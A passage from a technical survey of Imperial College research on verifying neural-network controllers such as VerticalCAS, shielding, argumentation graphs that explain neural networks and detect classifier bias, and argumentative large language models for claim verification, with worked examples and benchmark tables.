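The second case study was VerticalCAS, an aircraft collision-avoidance system consisting of nine networks, each with five hidden layers of 20 units. Every second it advises the pilot, for example to climb, and the pilot responds with one of up to three accelerations. At the start, the pilot's aircraft is descending towards another aircraft that is 129 to 133 feet below and 25 seconds away. The specification required the two aircraft to be more than 100 feet apart in altitude after $k$ seconds, for $k$ up to 10.

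At an initial descent of 19.5 feet per second, the property held in every case, and the single program proved each one in under half a second. At 22.5 feet per second, VenMAS found a violation. In it, the system advises a climb every second and the pilot responds with the gentlest acceleration allowed, a quarter of g. The gap shrinks from 129 feet to 110.5, 100.1 and then 97.7 feet. Steeper descents near the boundary between safe and unsafe were much harder to check. Some ten-step queries took 20 to 30 minutes, and one exceeded the one-hour limit.

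These results provide little evidence about actual collisions. A near mid-air collision also requires the aircraft to be within 500 feet horizontally, but the violation occurs 22 seconds before they meet, when they are still farther apart. The proofs don't cover the dangerous moment either, because ten steps end 15 seconds before the aircraft meet.

### When the number of steps is unlimited

The ten-step proof for the frozen lake holds for any number of steps, because the lake has nine tiles and the agent has no memory. If the agent can reach a tile at all, it can do so within eight steps. No such limit exists when the states are real numbers. Akintunde and colleagues prove that no algorithm can decide, for every neural agent-environment system, whether it will eventually reach a given set of states. This holds even if the environment is deterministic.

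The proof again uses a Turing machine, but stores its tape in the digits of two numbers, one for each side of the machine's head. If the symbols to the right are 1 and 2, the right-hand number is 0.12. To move right, the system multiplies this number by 10 to get 1.2, reads off the 1 and keeps 0.2. It then adds the symbol it just wrote to the left-hand number and divides by 10. These operations are piecewise linear, so either the environment can do them, or the network can do them while the environment copies its output. The system reaches the state that represents halting exactly when the machine halts. The construction needs numbers with unlimited digits. On a real computer the number of states is finite, so the question is decidable in principle, but there are usually far too many states to search.

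Many individual systems are still easy to verify. In a 2018 paper, Akintunde and colleagues propose collecting the states reachable in up to $n$ steps, and increasing $n$ until another step adds no new states. This never stops for the robot and the wall, because every step brings the robot to distances it has not reached before. An invariant works better here. If $x$ is between 1 and 2, then $0.5x + 0.5$ is too, so checking a single step proves that the robot never crosses the mark.

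### Strategies of several agents

In *Verifying Strategic Abilities of Neural-symbolic Multi-agent Systems*, Akintunde, Botoeva and colleagues combine this approach with the strategic logic used in MCMAS. Their agents are neural-symbolic: a network interprets the surroundings, and ordinary rules determine which actions the agent may take. In the aircraft example, two pilots each receive advice from their own collision-avoidance networks and choose how hard to accelerate. The formula

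$$\langle\!\langle \mathit{own} \rangle\!\rangle X^k\, \mathit{safe}$$

means that the first pilot has a strategy that keeps the aircraft safely apart after $k$ steps, whatever the second pilot does. The complexity bounds are the same as for bounded CTL.

A positive answer should be interpreted with care because Akintunde and colleagues use the default setting of MCMAS, which does not require strategies to be uniform. As with the agent at the closed safe, the strategy may depend on differences between situations that the pilot cannot see.

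This work assumes a fixed number of agents. In *Formal Verification of Parameterised Neural-symbolic Multi-agent Systems*, Kouvaros, Botoeva and De Bonis-Campbell (2024) study systems with any number of neural-symbolic agents, extending the lab's earlier question about swarms of any size to agents that use neural networks for perception.

### What closed-loop tools can do in 2026

ARCH-COMP is an annual friendly competition for tools that verify physical systems, with a category for neural network controllers. VenMAS took part in an earlier edition, but *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) covers four tools, none of them from Imperial. Most of the benchmarks have nonlinear, continuous-time dynamics, so the tools over-approximate the reachable states instead of encoding them exactly. To limit how much error accumulates, they use richer descriptions than intervals,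 such as polynomials that capture how the state and the action vary together.

The table gives the time in seconds that three of the tools took to prove some of the specifications:

| Benchmark | Control steps | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car keeps its distance when the car ahead brakes | 50 | 3.2 | 2.9 | 0.5 |
| Unicycle reaches a target | 50 | 8.0 | 10.5 | 7.1 |
| Double pendulum stays within limits | 20 | not proved | 67 | 825 |
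| Quadrotor reaches a set height | 50 | 33 | 3,466 | not proved |
| Robot avoids an obstacle, standard training | 30 | 412 | 135 | not proved |
| Robot avoids an obstacle, robust training | 30 | 2.3 | 22 | 7.6 |

The last two rows concern the same task and network architecture. Robust training updated the weights using whole sets of states instead of single points, and CORA verified the resulting controller about 180 times faster. Splitting the set of initial states also makes a large difference. CROWN-Reach divided the quadrotor's initial states into 1,024 pieces, while JuliaReach could prove the property only for a range of initial states a hundredth as wide in each of six dimensions.

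Accumulated error remains a common reason for failure. In a benchmark where one spacecraft docks with another, simulations looked stable over 40 seconds, but the set of reachable states computed by CORA exploded. No tool fully solved this benchmark, which Sasaki and colleagues attribute to its non-linear specification. A cart that balances a pole updates its controls every 0.02 seconds, so a proof covering ten seconds has to account for 500 decisions. CORA completed this proof only after the initial range was reduced to 40% of its original size in each of four dimensions, which leaves less than 3% of the original volume.

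The controllers are also small, with at most a thousand neurons, five hidden layers and 12 inputs, so none of them works from camera images. The benchmarks were the same as in 2025, and the set of solved problems hardly changed.

VerticalCAS was among them, but the tools did not cover all of the pilot's choices. They assumed the pilot followed one rule for the whole run, always choosing either the middle acceleration or the one that brings the aircraft closest together. At a descent of 22.5 feet per second, CORA and CROWN-Reach both proved the system safe under the first rule and found a violation under the second. JuliaReach tried only the first rule, so its proof misses the violation that VenMAS had found by considering every choice.

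### Shielding

Francesco Belardinelli's group at Imperial studies an alternative called shielding. A shield is a program that uses a model of the environment to check each action the agent proposes, and replaces any action that could lead to an unsafe state. It can be used while the agent is still learning, when a proof about the network would be out of date after the next change to its weights.

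On the frozen lake, a shield needs only the map and the rule for slipping. On tile 2, which is next to the hole at tile 3, "left" is the only direction the agent can choose without risking a slip into the hole. Tiles 4, 6 and 8 also have one safe direction each, and on the other tiles every direction is safe. With this shield, even an agent with an untrained network would never fall in. The shield does not use the network's weights, so the size of the network makes no difference.

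Shielding provides no guarantee about the network itself. The network may output a fatal action at every step, so safety depends on the shield running every time. The agent may also never reach its goal, because the shield only prevents harm. The shield has to intervene while a safe action still exists, which for an aircraft that is already descending means looking several seconds ahead.

The shield's model must also be accurate. If the ice could carry the agent two tiles at once, "left" would be unsafe in some places where the map suggests it is safe. For environments too complex to model by hand, a shield can learn its model from experience and simulate a limited number of steps ahead. It can then guarantee at best that the agent will probably stay safe, and only as far as the learned model is accurate.

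## Explaining a model's output with a graph of arguments

A proof can show that a network behaves as specified, but it doesn't give an applicant the reasons for a particular decision. Toni's group uses graphs of arguments to find those reasons. The approach builds on abstract argumentation, which Phan Minh Dung introduced in 1995.

### Arguments, attacks and acceptable sets

An abstract argumentation framework consists of a set of arguments and a record of which arguments attack which. It leaves out what the arguments say, so only the links between them count. Suppose a lender considers three arguments:

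- A: The lender should approve the loan.
- B: The applicant owes too much. (This attacks A.)
- C: The record of her debt is out of date. (This attacks B.)

An admissible set is a set of arguments that someone could reasonably accept together. A set is conflict-free if none of its members attacks another. It defends an argument if it contains an attacker for each of that argument's attackers. A set is admissible if it is conflict-free and defends all its members. Here {A, C} is admissible because C attacks B, the only argument that attacks A. The set {A} is not admissible because it contains no attacker of B.

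Some graphs have admissible sets that conflict with each other. *Interpreting Neural Networks as Quantitative Argumentation Frameworks* (Potyka, 2020) gives the example of an investor who can buy or sell a company's stock. The two decisions attack each other, so {buy} and {sell} are both admissible. A semantics is a rule for choosing among such sets. The grounded semantics, which is the most cautious, starts with the arguments that nothing attacks and keeps adding any arguments the set defends. It accepts A and C in the loan example, but neither decision in the stock example.

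In Potyka's full example, one expert recommends selling, while two others dispute his reasons and recommend buying. Attacks can represent the dispute, but not that each expert's view favours a decision. With attacks alone, buying and selling would remain tied, even though two experts have rebutted the only case for selling. Later researchers therefore added a second kind of link, support. According to *A Little of That Human Touch* (Rago, 2024), user studies have confirmed that people reason with support and distinguish it from defence, which is an attack on an attacker.

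### Base scores and the DF-QuAD rule

A quantitative bipolar argumentation framework (QBAF) is a graph of arguments linked by attacks and supports. Each argument has a base score between 0 and 1, which is its strength before its attackers and supporters are counted. A gradual semantics is a deterministic rule that computes every argument's final strength from the base scores and links.

Toni's group often uses a rule called DF-QuAD, which Ayoobi, Potyka and colleagues (2025) set out in *Argumentative Debates for Transparent Bias Detection*. Suppose an argument has base score $b$, attackers with strengths $a_1, \dots, a_m$ and supporters with strengths $s_1, \dots, s_n$. The rule first combines each group and takes the difference:

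$$d = \Big(1 - \prod_{j}(1 - s_j)\Big) - \Big(1 - \prod_{i}(1 - a_i)\Big)$$

A group with no members counts as 0. The difference then moves the base score up or down:

$$\text{strength} = \begin{cases} b + (1 - b)\,d & \text{if } d \ge 0 \\ b + b\,d & \text{if } d < 0 \end{cases}$$

If the supporters are stronger, the argument's score rises from its base score by a fraction $d$ of the distance to 1. If the attackers are stronger, the score falls by a fraction $|d|$ of the base score.

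For example, let A (approve the loan) have a base score of 0.5. B (the applicant owes too much) attacks it with strength 0.6, and D (she repaid her earlier loans on time) supports it with strength 0.8. Then $d = 0.8 - 0.6 = 0.2$, and the strength of A is $0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.2 = 0.6$. If the lender approves loans when the strength of A is above 0.5, the applicant gets the loan.

The program handles longer chains the same way, starting with the arguments that have no attackers or supporters. If C (the record is out of date) attacks B with strength 0.5, B falls from 0.6 to 0.3. The difference at A is now 0.5, so its strength rises to 0.75. In a graph without loops, one pass is enough. With loops, the program has to update the strengths repeatedly, and they may never settle. Potyka describes a graph whose strengths end up alternating between two states.

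Potyka points out a weakness in DF-QuAD. If an argument has an attacker and a supporter that both have strength 1, $d$ is 0 and the argument keeps its base score, however many other attackers or supporters it has. Some other semantics avoid this by adding the strengths instead of multiplying. Two lenders with the same graph could therefore reach different decisions if they chose different semantics.

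### Reading a neural network as a QBAF

In the loan example a person wrote the arguments. Potyka, who often works with Toni, shows that a trained network can itself be read as a QBAF. His version applies to networks whose neurons use the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1:

$$\mathrm{logistic}(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

Each neuron applies this function to the weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant called its bias. The translation has three parts:

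- Each neuron becomes an argument, and its output is the argument's strength.
- The logistic of the bias is the base score.
- A connection with a positive weight is a support, and one with a negative weight is an attack.

For example, a neuron with bias 0, inputs 1 and 0.5, and weights 2 and −2 has a base score of $\mathrm{logistic}(0) = 0.5$. The first input supports the neuron and the second attacks it, so the weighted sum is $2 \times 1 - 2 \times 0.5 = 1$. The neuron's strength is $\mathrm{logistic}(1)$, or about 0.73. Without the attack it would be $\mathrm{logistic}(2)$, or about 0.88.

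The strengths match the network's calculations exactly, because Potyka defines a gradual semantics that does the same arithmetic. He also checked this semantics against 14 properties that researchers consider desirable. One is that an attacker and a supporter of equal strength cancel out. The semantics satisfies the properties more fully than DF-QuAD does, although nobody designed neural networks to satisfy them. The only exceptions are arguments with a base score of exactly 0 or 1, whose strengths can never change.

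The ReLU networks in Lomuscio's work would need an adapted version of the method, because ReLU's output has no upper limit and an argument strength of 7 has no obvious meaning. A more serious difficulty is that a hidden neuron is an argument only in Dung's abstract sense. It has attackers and supporters, but it contains no statement that a person could agree or disagree with. Potyka accepts that such networks "remain difficult to understand due to their size and density".

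### SpArX and what compression loses

In *SpArX* (2023), Ayoobi, Potyka and Toni shrink the network before they translate it. They group hidden neurons in the same layer that have similar outputs and replace each group with a single neuron. The new neuron's bias and incoming weights are averages over the group, and its outgoing weights are sums, so it has about as much influence as the group had.

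Suppose two hidden neurons output 0.80 and 0.82, and connect to the final neuron with weights 1.5 and −0.5. Together they contribute $1.2 - 0.41 = 0.79$. A merged neuron with output 0.81 and weight 1 contributes 0.81. If the final neuron has bias 0 and no other inputs, its output changes only from 0.688 to 0.692, but the merge replaces a support and an attack in the graph with a single support.

The *SpArX* paper notes that an explanation can match a network's outputs without being faithful to how the network produces them, so it measures two kinds of error. Input-output error is the difference between the outputs of the compressed and original networks. Structural error is the difference between each merged neuron's output and the outputs of the neurons it replaces. Both errors are very small in the example above, so low errors don't guarantee that the compressed graph contains every important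 attack.

Ayoobi, Potyka and Toni report that SpArX is more faithful than the methods they compared it with, including LIME, which fits a simple model to a network's behaviour around one input. That model has no hidden neurons, so it cannot represent the network's internal steps. SpArX's graph can represent them, but it is exact only for the compressed network, and the error grows as the graph gets smaller. *ILLC* (2025) proposes compressing one layer at a time to reduce the structural error.

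### Scores for individual arguments

Even a compressed graph may have dozens of arguments, and a user may want to know which ones most affected the result. Attribution methods score each argument by its effect on the argument the user asks about. One such method measures how sensitive that argument's strength is to each base score. In the three-argument loan example, raising D's base score by 0.01 would raise A's strength by 0.005, and raising B's by the same amount would lower it by 0.005, so B and D matter equally by this measure.

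An argument's Shapley value, a measure from game theory, is the average change in the result when that argument is added to the graph, taken over every order in which the arguments could be added. Adding D raises A's strength by 0.4 whether or not B is already there, and adding B always lowers it by 0.3, so their Shapley values are 0.4 and -0.3. These sum to 0.1, which is how far A's strength is above its base score. Shapley values show how much each argument contributes to the current result, whereas sensitivity shows how a small correction would change it. *Contribution Functions for Quantitative Bipolar Argumentation Graphs* (2024) compares methods like these by the principles they satisfy.

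SHAP, a widely used explanation method, applies Shapley values to a model's input features. It works with almost any model, but it gives only one number per feature and does not show how the features interact inside the model.

Peacock, Mansi and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impact of Sparsification on Quantitative Argumentative Explanations in Neural Networks*, tested whether attribution scores survive SpArX compression. They scored arguments by sensitivity and links by approximate Shapley values, before and after compression. The table gives the percentage of the ten highest-scoring arguments or links that stayed in the top ten when they removed 20% or 80% of the hidden neurons:

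| Dataset | Arguments, 20% | Arguments, 80% | Links, 20% | Links, 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris (flowers) | 58 | 73 | 28 | 39 |
| Diabetes | 82 | 59 | 25 | 49 |
| Cancer | 78 | 60 | 27 | 28 |
| COMPAS (criminal defendants) | 88 | 60 | 31 | 62 |

Peacock and colleagues conclude that compression preserves argument scores well but not link scores, which somewhat overstates the result for arguments. At 80% compression, about four of the ten most important arguments dropped out on three of the datasets. Link scores are preserved less well, even under light compression. They are preserved better under heavier compression, possibly because a smaller graph has fewer links to choose from. The two tests also used different networks, with 10 to 100 neurons per hidden layer for arguments and only 2 to 10 for links, because Shapley values take so long to compute.

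Neither kind of score depends on the weights of the links, although the translated graph matches the network partly because of those weights. So a user who wants to know which attack was decisive for the network has little reason to trust the link scores from a compressed graph.

### Bias detection as a debate

ABIDE, which Ayoobi and colleagues presented at the AAAI conference in 2026, builds its graph from arguments that people can read rather than from hidden neurons. It treats the classifier as a black box and checks for bias against a person's group based on how the classifier treats similar people.

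Suppose a woman applies for a loan, and the 40 applicants most similar to her are 20 women and 20 men. The classifier approves 45% of the women and 70% of the men. ABIDE creates an argument for each group, with the approval rate as its base score. A third argument, "women are at a disadvantage here", has a base score of 0. The men's approval rate supports it and the women's attacks it. Under DF-QuAD, its strength is $0.70 - 0.45 = 0.25$, the difference between the approval rates. A fourth argument, "women are at an advantage here", has the support and attack swapped, and its strength is 0.

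In ABIDE, an opponent can object that the sample is too small, that it leaves out people who fall between those it includes, or that nearly everyone in it belongs to one group. If the lender wants at least 50 people, the first objection has a strength of $10/50 = 0.2$. The combined attack is then $1 - 0.55 \times 0.8 = 0.56$, and the argument that women are at a disadvantage falls from 0.25 to 0.14.

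ABIDE then combines the results from several neighbourhoods into the strength of a final argument that the classifier is biased. In the main experiments, these neighbourhoods were the 50, 100 and 200 most similar people. The smaller neighbourhoods lie inside the larger ones, so the closest people count three times. If each neighbourhood gave a strength of 0.25, DF-QuAD would combine them into $1 - 0.75^3 = 0.58$, even if the larger neighbourhoods added little new evidence. The final strength is therefore hard to interpret as an amount of bias.

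Ayoobi and colleagues first tested ABIDE on three classifiers with known biases. One rejected all women, another rejected all black women, and the third rejected women only in neighbourhoods where they were already at a disadvantage. ABIDE identified the affected people perfectly for all three. An earlier argument-based method by Waller, Rodrigues and Cocarascu did equally well on the first classifier but found none of the bias in the second, because it examines one feature at a time. It found 22% of the cases in the third.

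They also tested models whose true bias nobody knows. In a sample of 1,000 people from COMPAS, a US dataset often used in research on fairness, ABIDE found 77 cases of bias against African Americans by a simple statistical model and 129 by GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. The earlier method found 2 and 0. ABIDE's results agree with other research on COMPAS, but a higher count isn't necessarily more accurate.

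The graph can also serve as a script for a debate. One side cites the difference in success rates, and the other replies that some African Americans in the group do get parole or that the group is too small. Ayoobi and colleagues contrast this with AI debates in which a separate judge picks the winner, perhaps for unstated reasons. In ABIDE, the arguments determine the verdict about bias, so the explanation is faithful to that verdict, but it doesn't show what inside the classifier caused the bias. Ayoobi and colleagues have left debates with real users to future work.

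### Evidence from users

Researchers often justify argument graphs by saying that people naturally explain things with arguments. This doesn't show that people find the resulting explanations useful, and Rago notes that the field has too few user studies. He and his colleagues tested written, tabular and conversational explanations for a film recommender based on arguments. All three improved people's understanding of the system and their trust in it, but people preferred different formats. In *Deep Argumentative Explanations* (2020), Albini, Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues found that people could understand explanations drawn from the inner layers of neural networks and that these explanations agreed with people's own judgement.

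Rago, Palfi and colleagues (2025) looked more closely at the format of explanations. They explained the predictions of QCancer, a tool that estimates a person's risk of cancer, to members of the public and medical students. Some explanations used SHAP and were shown as charts. Others used Occlusion-1, a simpler method that removes one feature at a time and measures how the prediction changes, and were shown as either charts or text.

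Overall, participants felt that they understood the Occlusion-1 explanations better than the SHAP ones, and they trusted them more. But when the researchers compared individual formats, only the Occlusion-1 text, not the Occlusion-1 charts, did better than the SHAP charts. The researchers conclude that participants probably preferred text and that format often matters more than content.

The study did not test argument graphs or SHAP explanations in text form, so it doesn't show how a graph would compare. It also measured how well people felt they understood, not whether they understood correctly. If format has such a strong effect, people could trust a well-written but unfaithful explanation more than a faithful one in a confusing chart.

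People also do not always reason the way a gradual semantics would suggest. Gorur, Rago and Toni (2025) studied forecasters who gave arguments for their predictions. Accuracy improved when the researchers removed predictions that did not fit the forecaster's own arguments. In a separate experiment, however, people generally did not make their predictions fit their arguments, even though this rule seems obvious.

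### When the graph is as large as the model

A direct translation of a network has one argument for each neuron. A network with ten inputs, two hidden layers of 100 neurons each and one output becomes a graph with 211 arguments and 11,100 links. This graph only relabels the network, so it is hardly easier to understand. SpArX could remove 90% of the hidden neurons, but the remaining 31 arguments and 210 links would still be too many for most people to follow, and the smaller graph would be less faithful to the network.

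Rago agrees that a graph is not a sufficient explanation on its own. He thinks a program should use it to produce text, tables or conversations that suit the user. For example, a user might click on an argument to see what supports it. In one text classifier, the selected argument was a hidden filter that attacked the label "Business", and the program highlighted the words that had activated it. They were mostly military terms, which gave the filter a meaning a person could understand.

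Showing only part of a large graph makes it easier to explore, but a user who sees the five strongest arguments has to trust that the hundreds of others don't change the explanation. Many weak arguments can together outweigh a few strong ones, so researchers can measure how much of the output the visible arguments account for. They also have to check that the meaning given to a hidden neuron holds on other inputs, since a filter that responds to military terms in one article may respond to something else in the next.

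A small graph that computes the decision itself, as in ABIDE and the film recommender, avoids these problems, but the system can then use only the considerations its arguments express. This may be the only practical option for large language models at present. Rago wrote in 2024 that he knew of no way to represent a transformer, the type of network behind these models, as a graph of arguments. He suggested adding an argumentative layer around the language model instead, which is what argumentative large language models (ArgLLMs) do.

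## Argumentative large language models

*Argumentative Large Language Models for Explainable and Contestable Claim Verification* (Freedman, Dejl and colleagues, 2024) introduced argumentative large language models (ArgLLMs) as a way to decide whether a statement is true.

### From a claim to a verdict

An ArgLLM reaches its verdict in three steps:

1. It asks a language model for one short argument that supports the claim and one that attacks it. The model may answer "N/A" if it has no convincing argument.
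2. In a separate prompt, it asks the model how confident it is in each argument, from 0% to 100%. The model should consider both whether the argument is true and how well it supports or refutes the claim. The answer becomes the argument's base score.
3. It applies the DF-QuAD rule to the resulting QBAF. The verdict is "true" if the claim's final strength is above 0.5, and "false" otherwise.

Freedman and colleagues illustrate this with the claim that Kepler's works were once banned in Spain. The language model, Mixtral, wrote a supporting argument that the works were once controversial and scored it 0.85. It scored the attacking argument, about the lack of precise historical records, 0.70. If the claim starts at a neutral 0.5, its strength is

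$$0.5 + 0.5 \times (0.85 - 0.70) = 0.575$$

and the verdict is "true". The paper's figure gives 0.75, however. To get that result from the same two arguments, the claim has to start at about 0.71, because $0.71 + 0.29 \times 0.15 \approx 0.75$. The figure therefore appears to use a variant of the method that also asks the model for its confidence in the claim itself, and starts from that number.

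The starting score strongly affects how easily the arguments can change the verdict. At 0.5, the stronger argument always decides it. At 0.71, the verdict would be "true" without any arguments, and the attacking argument would have to score about 0.29 higher than the supporting argument to reverse it. At 0.9, the gap would have to be 0.44.

### Accuracy on three sets of claims

Freedman and colleagues used language models to turn questions and answers from three existing datasets into statements, then checked and corrected the statements by hand. In the main experiments, each set had 500 claims, half of them true, so guessing would score 50%:

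- TruthfulClaim comes from TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions.
- StrategyClaim comes from StrategyQA, whose questions take several unstated steps of reasoning to answer.
- MedClaim comes from MedQA, a set of questions from medical board exams. Each claim comes with background information that the model should assume is true.

They tested seven models: Mistral 7B, Mixtral, Gemma 7B, Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3 8B, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o mini. They also ran a larger model, GPT-4o, on MedClaim only.

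The four ArgLLM variants come from two choices. The claim's starting score is either 0.5 or the model's own estimate. The graph has either one layer, with one argument supporting the claim and one attacking it, or two layers. In the two-layer graph, each of those arguments has its own supporter and attacker, which makes seven arguments including the claim.

There were three baselines. One asks the model directly whether the claim is true. Another asks for its confidence in the claim and counts anything above 50% as "true". Chain-of-thought prompting has the model reason step by step, then passes the reasoning back to it for a final answer. The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over the seven models, with GPT-4o separately:

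| Method | TruthfulClaim | StrategyClaim | MedClaim | MedClaim, GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct question | 72 | 66 | 60 | 85 |
| Estimated confidence | 72 | 65 | 59 | 82 |
| Chain-of-thought | 74 | 68 | 62 | 85 |
| ArgLLM, starts at 0.5, one layer | 67 | 60 | 55 | 74 |
| ArgLLM, starts at 0.5, two layers | 67 | 61 | 56 | 76 |
| ArgLLM, estimated start, one layer | 74 | 66 | 58 | 83 |
| ArgLLM, estimated start, two layers | 73 | 65 | 58 | 80 |

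Freedman and colleagues conclude that ArgLLMs perform comparably to chain-of-thought. This is roughly right for the best variant, which averages 66.0% accuracy across the three datasets, against 68.1% for chain-of-thought. The best case for ArgLLMs was Mixtral on TruthfulClaim, with 81% against 76%. But chain-of-thought was ahead in 16 of the 21 combinations of model and dataset, and behind in four. With 500 claims, each accuracy has a margin of error of about four percentage points, so most of the individual gaps could be chance, but the overall pattern suggests ArgLLMs are slightly less accurate.

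The estimated-confidence baseline averages 65.7%, so adding two arguments to the same kind of estimate raises accuracy by only 0.3 points. When the claim starts at 0.5 and the arguments alone determine the result, accuracy drops to 60.4%, and a second layer raises it only to 61.6%. GPT-4o shows the same pattern, with 82% for its own estimate and 74% for one layer of arguments alone. The models' direct judgements evidently contain information about the claims that their arguments and scores do not capture. Freedman and colleagues suggest that even powerful models may have limited ability to write and score arguments without special training.

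The wording of the prompts also had a large effect. In a pilot with 200 claims from each of two datasets, Freedman and colleagues tried three prompts for writing arguments and three for scoring them. With estimated starting scores, average accuracy ranged from 59.1% to 67.5%, and the worst and best combinations differed only in the scoring prompt. This eight-point gap is four times the average gap between the best ArgLLM variant and chain-of-thought. The choice of semantics mattered much less. Replacing DF-QuAD with the quadratic energy rule, which adds strengths instead of multiplying them, gave similar but slightly lower accuracy.

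All these models are old by 2026 standards. Later experiments at Imperial used Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and GPT-4o mini, and a related method from other universities used GPT-4.1 mini. None of these was the most capable model of its time, so the results are weak evidence of how ArgLLMs would perform with a current frontier model. Such a model would probably write better arguments, but it would also classify more claims correctly without them.

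### Other ways to score an argument

Because the verdicts depend so heavily on the scores, a better way to obtain the scores might improve the verdicts. Zhou, Dejl and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Uncertainty Quantification Methods in Argumentative Large Language Models*, compared three methods with simply asking the model for a score. Each method has the model write ten versions of a text and measures how well they agree. Semantic entropy groups the versions by meaning and calculates how widely the model's probability is spread over the groups. Eccentricity and LUQ use a separate model to judge which versions imply each other, and LUQ also takes contradictions into account.

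The researchers tested the same three sets of claims and four variants with three language models, giving 36 configurations. Asking the model directly gave the best accuracy in 25 of them and was never significantly worse than the best method in the other 11. Its largest lead over the next best method was 14.6 points, with GPT-4o mini on TruthfulClaim, and it never trailed the best method by more than 2.8 points. LUQ came first in ten configurations, including one tie.

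One likely reason is that agreement between versions measures how consistently a model produces an argument, so a model that repeats the same bad argument ten times would get a high score. The comparison was also somewhat unfavourable to the three methods. Their raw scores do not lie between 0 and 1, so Zhou and colleagues converted them by sorting them into 20 equal-sized groups, which they acknowledge probably made the scores less accurate. They also ran each configuration only once, on fairly small models.

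The results also suggest that accuracy depends heavily on the starting score. With Gemma 2 on TruthfulClaim, eccentricity scores were so uninformative that a single layer of arguments gave 50.4% accuracy, no better than guessing. Accuracy with the same scoring method was 71.4% when the claim's starting score was the model's own estimate. A user of the second system would see a supporting argument, an attacking argument and a verdict that was usually right, even though the scored arguments added nothing to its accuracy.

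### Arguments from documents

ArgLLMs take their arguments from what the language model learned in training, so an argument may rest on something the model made up. *ArgRAG* (Zhu, Potyka and colleagues, 2025) uses retrieved documents as the arguments instead. It is a form of retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a program searches a collection of texts and gives the results to a language model. Zhu did this work at Stuttgart and Bosch, with co-authors at several other institutions, including Potyka at Cardiff.

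Every document starts with a base score of 0.5, as does the claim. The language model only labels each document as supporting, contradicting or irrelevant to the claim, and then identifies which of the remaining documents support or contradict each other. Those links run in both directions, so the graph contains loops. ArgRAG therefore updates the strengths repeatedly under the quadratic energy semantics until they settle. For an argument with base score $b$, let $E$ be the total strength of its supporters minus that of its attackers. If $E$ is positive, the argument's strength is

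$$b + (1 - b)\,\frac{E^2}{1 + E^2}$$

One of the paper's examples evaluates the claim that coffee improves cognitive performance. Two supporting documents have final strengths of 0.52 and 0.61, and one attacking document has a final strength of 0.39. This gives $E = 0.74$ and a claim strength of about 0.68, which matches the paper's 0.67 apart from rounding.

Zhu and colleagues tested ArgRAG on PubHealth, a set of public health claims, and RAGuard, a set of claims by US presidential candidates with evidence from Reddit discussions. The table gives accuracy in per cent for ArgRAG with ten documents per claim, next to the model without documents and the best of the other retrieval methods:

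| Claims and model | No documents | Best other retrieval method | ArgRAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| PubHealth, GPT-3.5 Turbo | 82.6 | 75.6 | 83.8 |
| PubHealth, GPT-4o mini | 84.0 | 75.4 | 85.5 |
| PubHealth, GPT-4.1 mini | 83.8 | 67.0 | 89.8 |
| RAGuard, GPT-3.5 Turbo | 76.8 | 69.7 | 80.4 |
| RAGuard, GPT-4o mini | 77.1 | 75.5 | 81.3 |
| RAGuard, GPT-4.1 mini | 72.5 | 73.7 | 80.4 |

ArgRAG improves on the model without documents by 1 to 8 points, a stronger result than ArgLLMs achieved over their baselines. This comparison is a better measure than ArgRAG's large leads over other retrieval methods, because those methods usually did worse than using no documents at all. ArgRAG discards irrelevant documents and, if none are left, asks the model to judge the claim unaided, which may account for some of its advantage over them.

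ArgRAG's explanations are also easier to check, since a reader can open the documents and see whether they support the claim. But because the base scores are equal, an anonymous Reddit comment initially counts as much as a clinical study. A user who notices this can correct it by changing the scores.

### Several models, forecasts and legal questions

Another way to get better arguments is to collect them from several language models. *MArgE* (2025) merges arguments from three open models into one graph and has GPT-4o mini score them. On two of the three claim sets, this was 3.5 and 1.0 points more accurate than GPT-4o mini's own chain-of-thought. On the third, MedClaim, it was less accurate, possibly because the open models supplying the arguments had less medical knowledge. MArgE consistently did better than running a separate ArgLLM on each model and combining the verdicts, so the gain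 did not come just from using more models.

In *Retrieval- and Argumentation-Enhanced Multi-Agent LLMs for Judgmental Forecasting*, Gorur, Rago and Toni apply the same idea to predictions, treating a future event as a claim to verify. Several agents, which may disagree about whether the event will happen, each bring evidence for and against it. Gorur and colleagues found that combining this evidence can improve accuracy, especially with three agents. Forecasts suit the method because there are often reasonable arguments on both sides, and the forecasts can eventually be checked against what happened.

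*Adaptive Collaboration of Arena-Based Argumentative LLMs for Explainable and Contestable Legal Reasoning* (2026) extends the approach to legal reasoning, using teams of expert agents to construct the arguments. The approach suits law because courts already decide cases by weighing arguments from two sides, and a losing party can challenge particular steps in the reasoning.

### ArgLLM-App

Imperial has made the method available as a web application, which Dejl, Gorur and Toni (2026) describe in *ArgLLM-App*. It handles any yes-or-no question, such as whether Ukraine will join the EU before 2030. Users see the graph and can adjust a base score with a slider, add an argument or upload a PDF for the language model to use. The system then recalculates the verdict. Users can also make these changes by typing in a chat window, and the system turns new information into supporters or attackers of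 the relevant arguments.

Users can choose between three semantics, one or two layers, and up to four supporters and four attackers per argument. Dejl and colleagues limit the graph to two layers to avoid overloading people, but the largest setting would still produce 8 arguments about the claim and 64 about those arguments, far more than most people would read. The prototype works only with OpenAI's models and serves one user at a time.

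### Where faithfulness stops

Freedman and colleagues say that an ArgLLM's explanations are faithful because the arguments and the semantics determine the final decision. They compare the graph to a decision tree, whose rules both produce and explain its output. Chain-of-thought doesn't guarantee faithfulness, since a model can write one line of reasoning and reach its answer for other reasons.

This claim is correct for the last step, because no consideration outside the graph can affect that calculation. *ARGORA* (Jin, Kim and colleagues, 2026) uses this property to measure how much each argument matters by removing it and recalculating. In the Kepler example with a neutral start, removing the supporter lowers the claim's strength from 0.575 to 0.15, which changes the verdict to "false". Removing the attacker raises it to 0.925. These are real causes of the verdict, but Jin and colleagues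 specify that they apply "within the explicit decision mechanism", meaning the graph and its semantics.

The graph doesn't show how the language model produced the arguments and scores. Suppose a lender's ArgLLM refuses a loan because the argument "her debt is too high" has a score of 0.9. The model might have given the same argument 0.6 for an applicant with a different name. The graph would correctly show that the debt argument decided the case, but not that the name had affected its score. The estimated starting score is even more opaque, since the model rates the whole claim without giving reasons.

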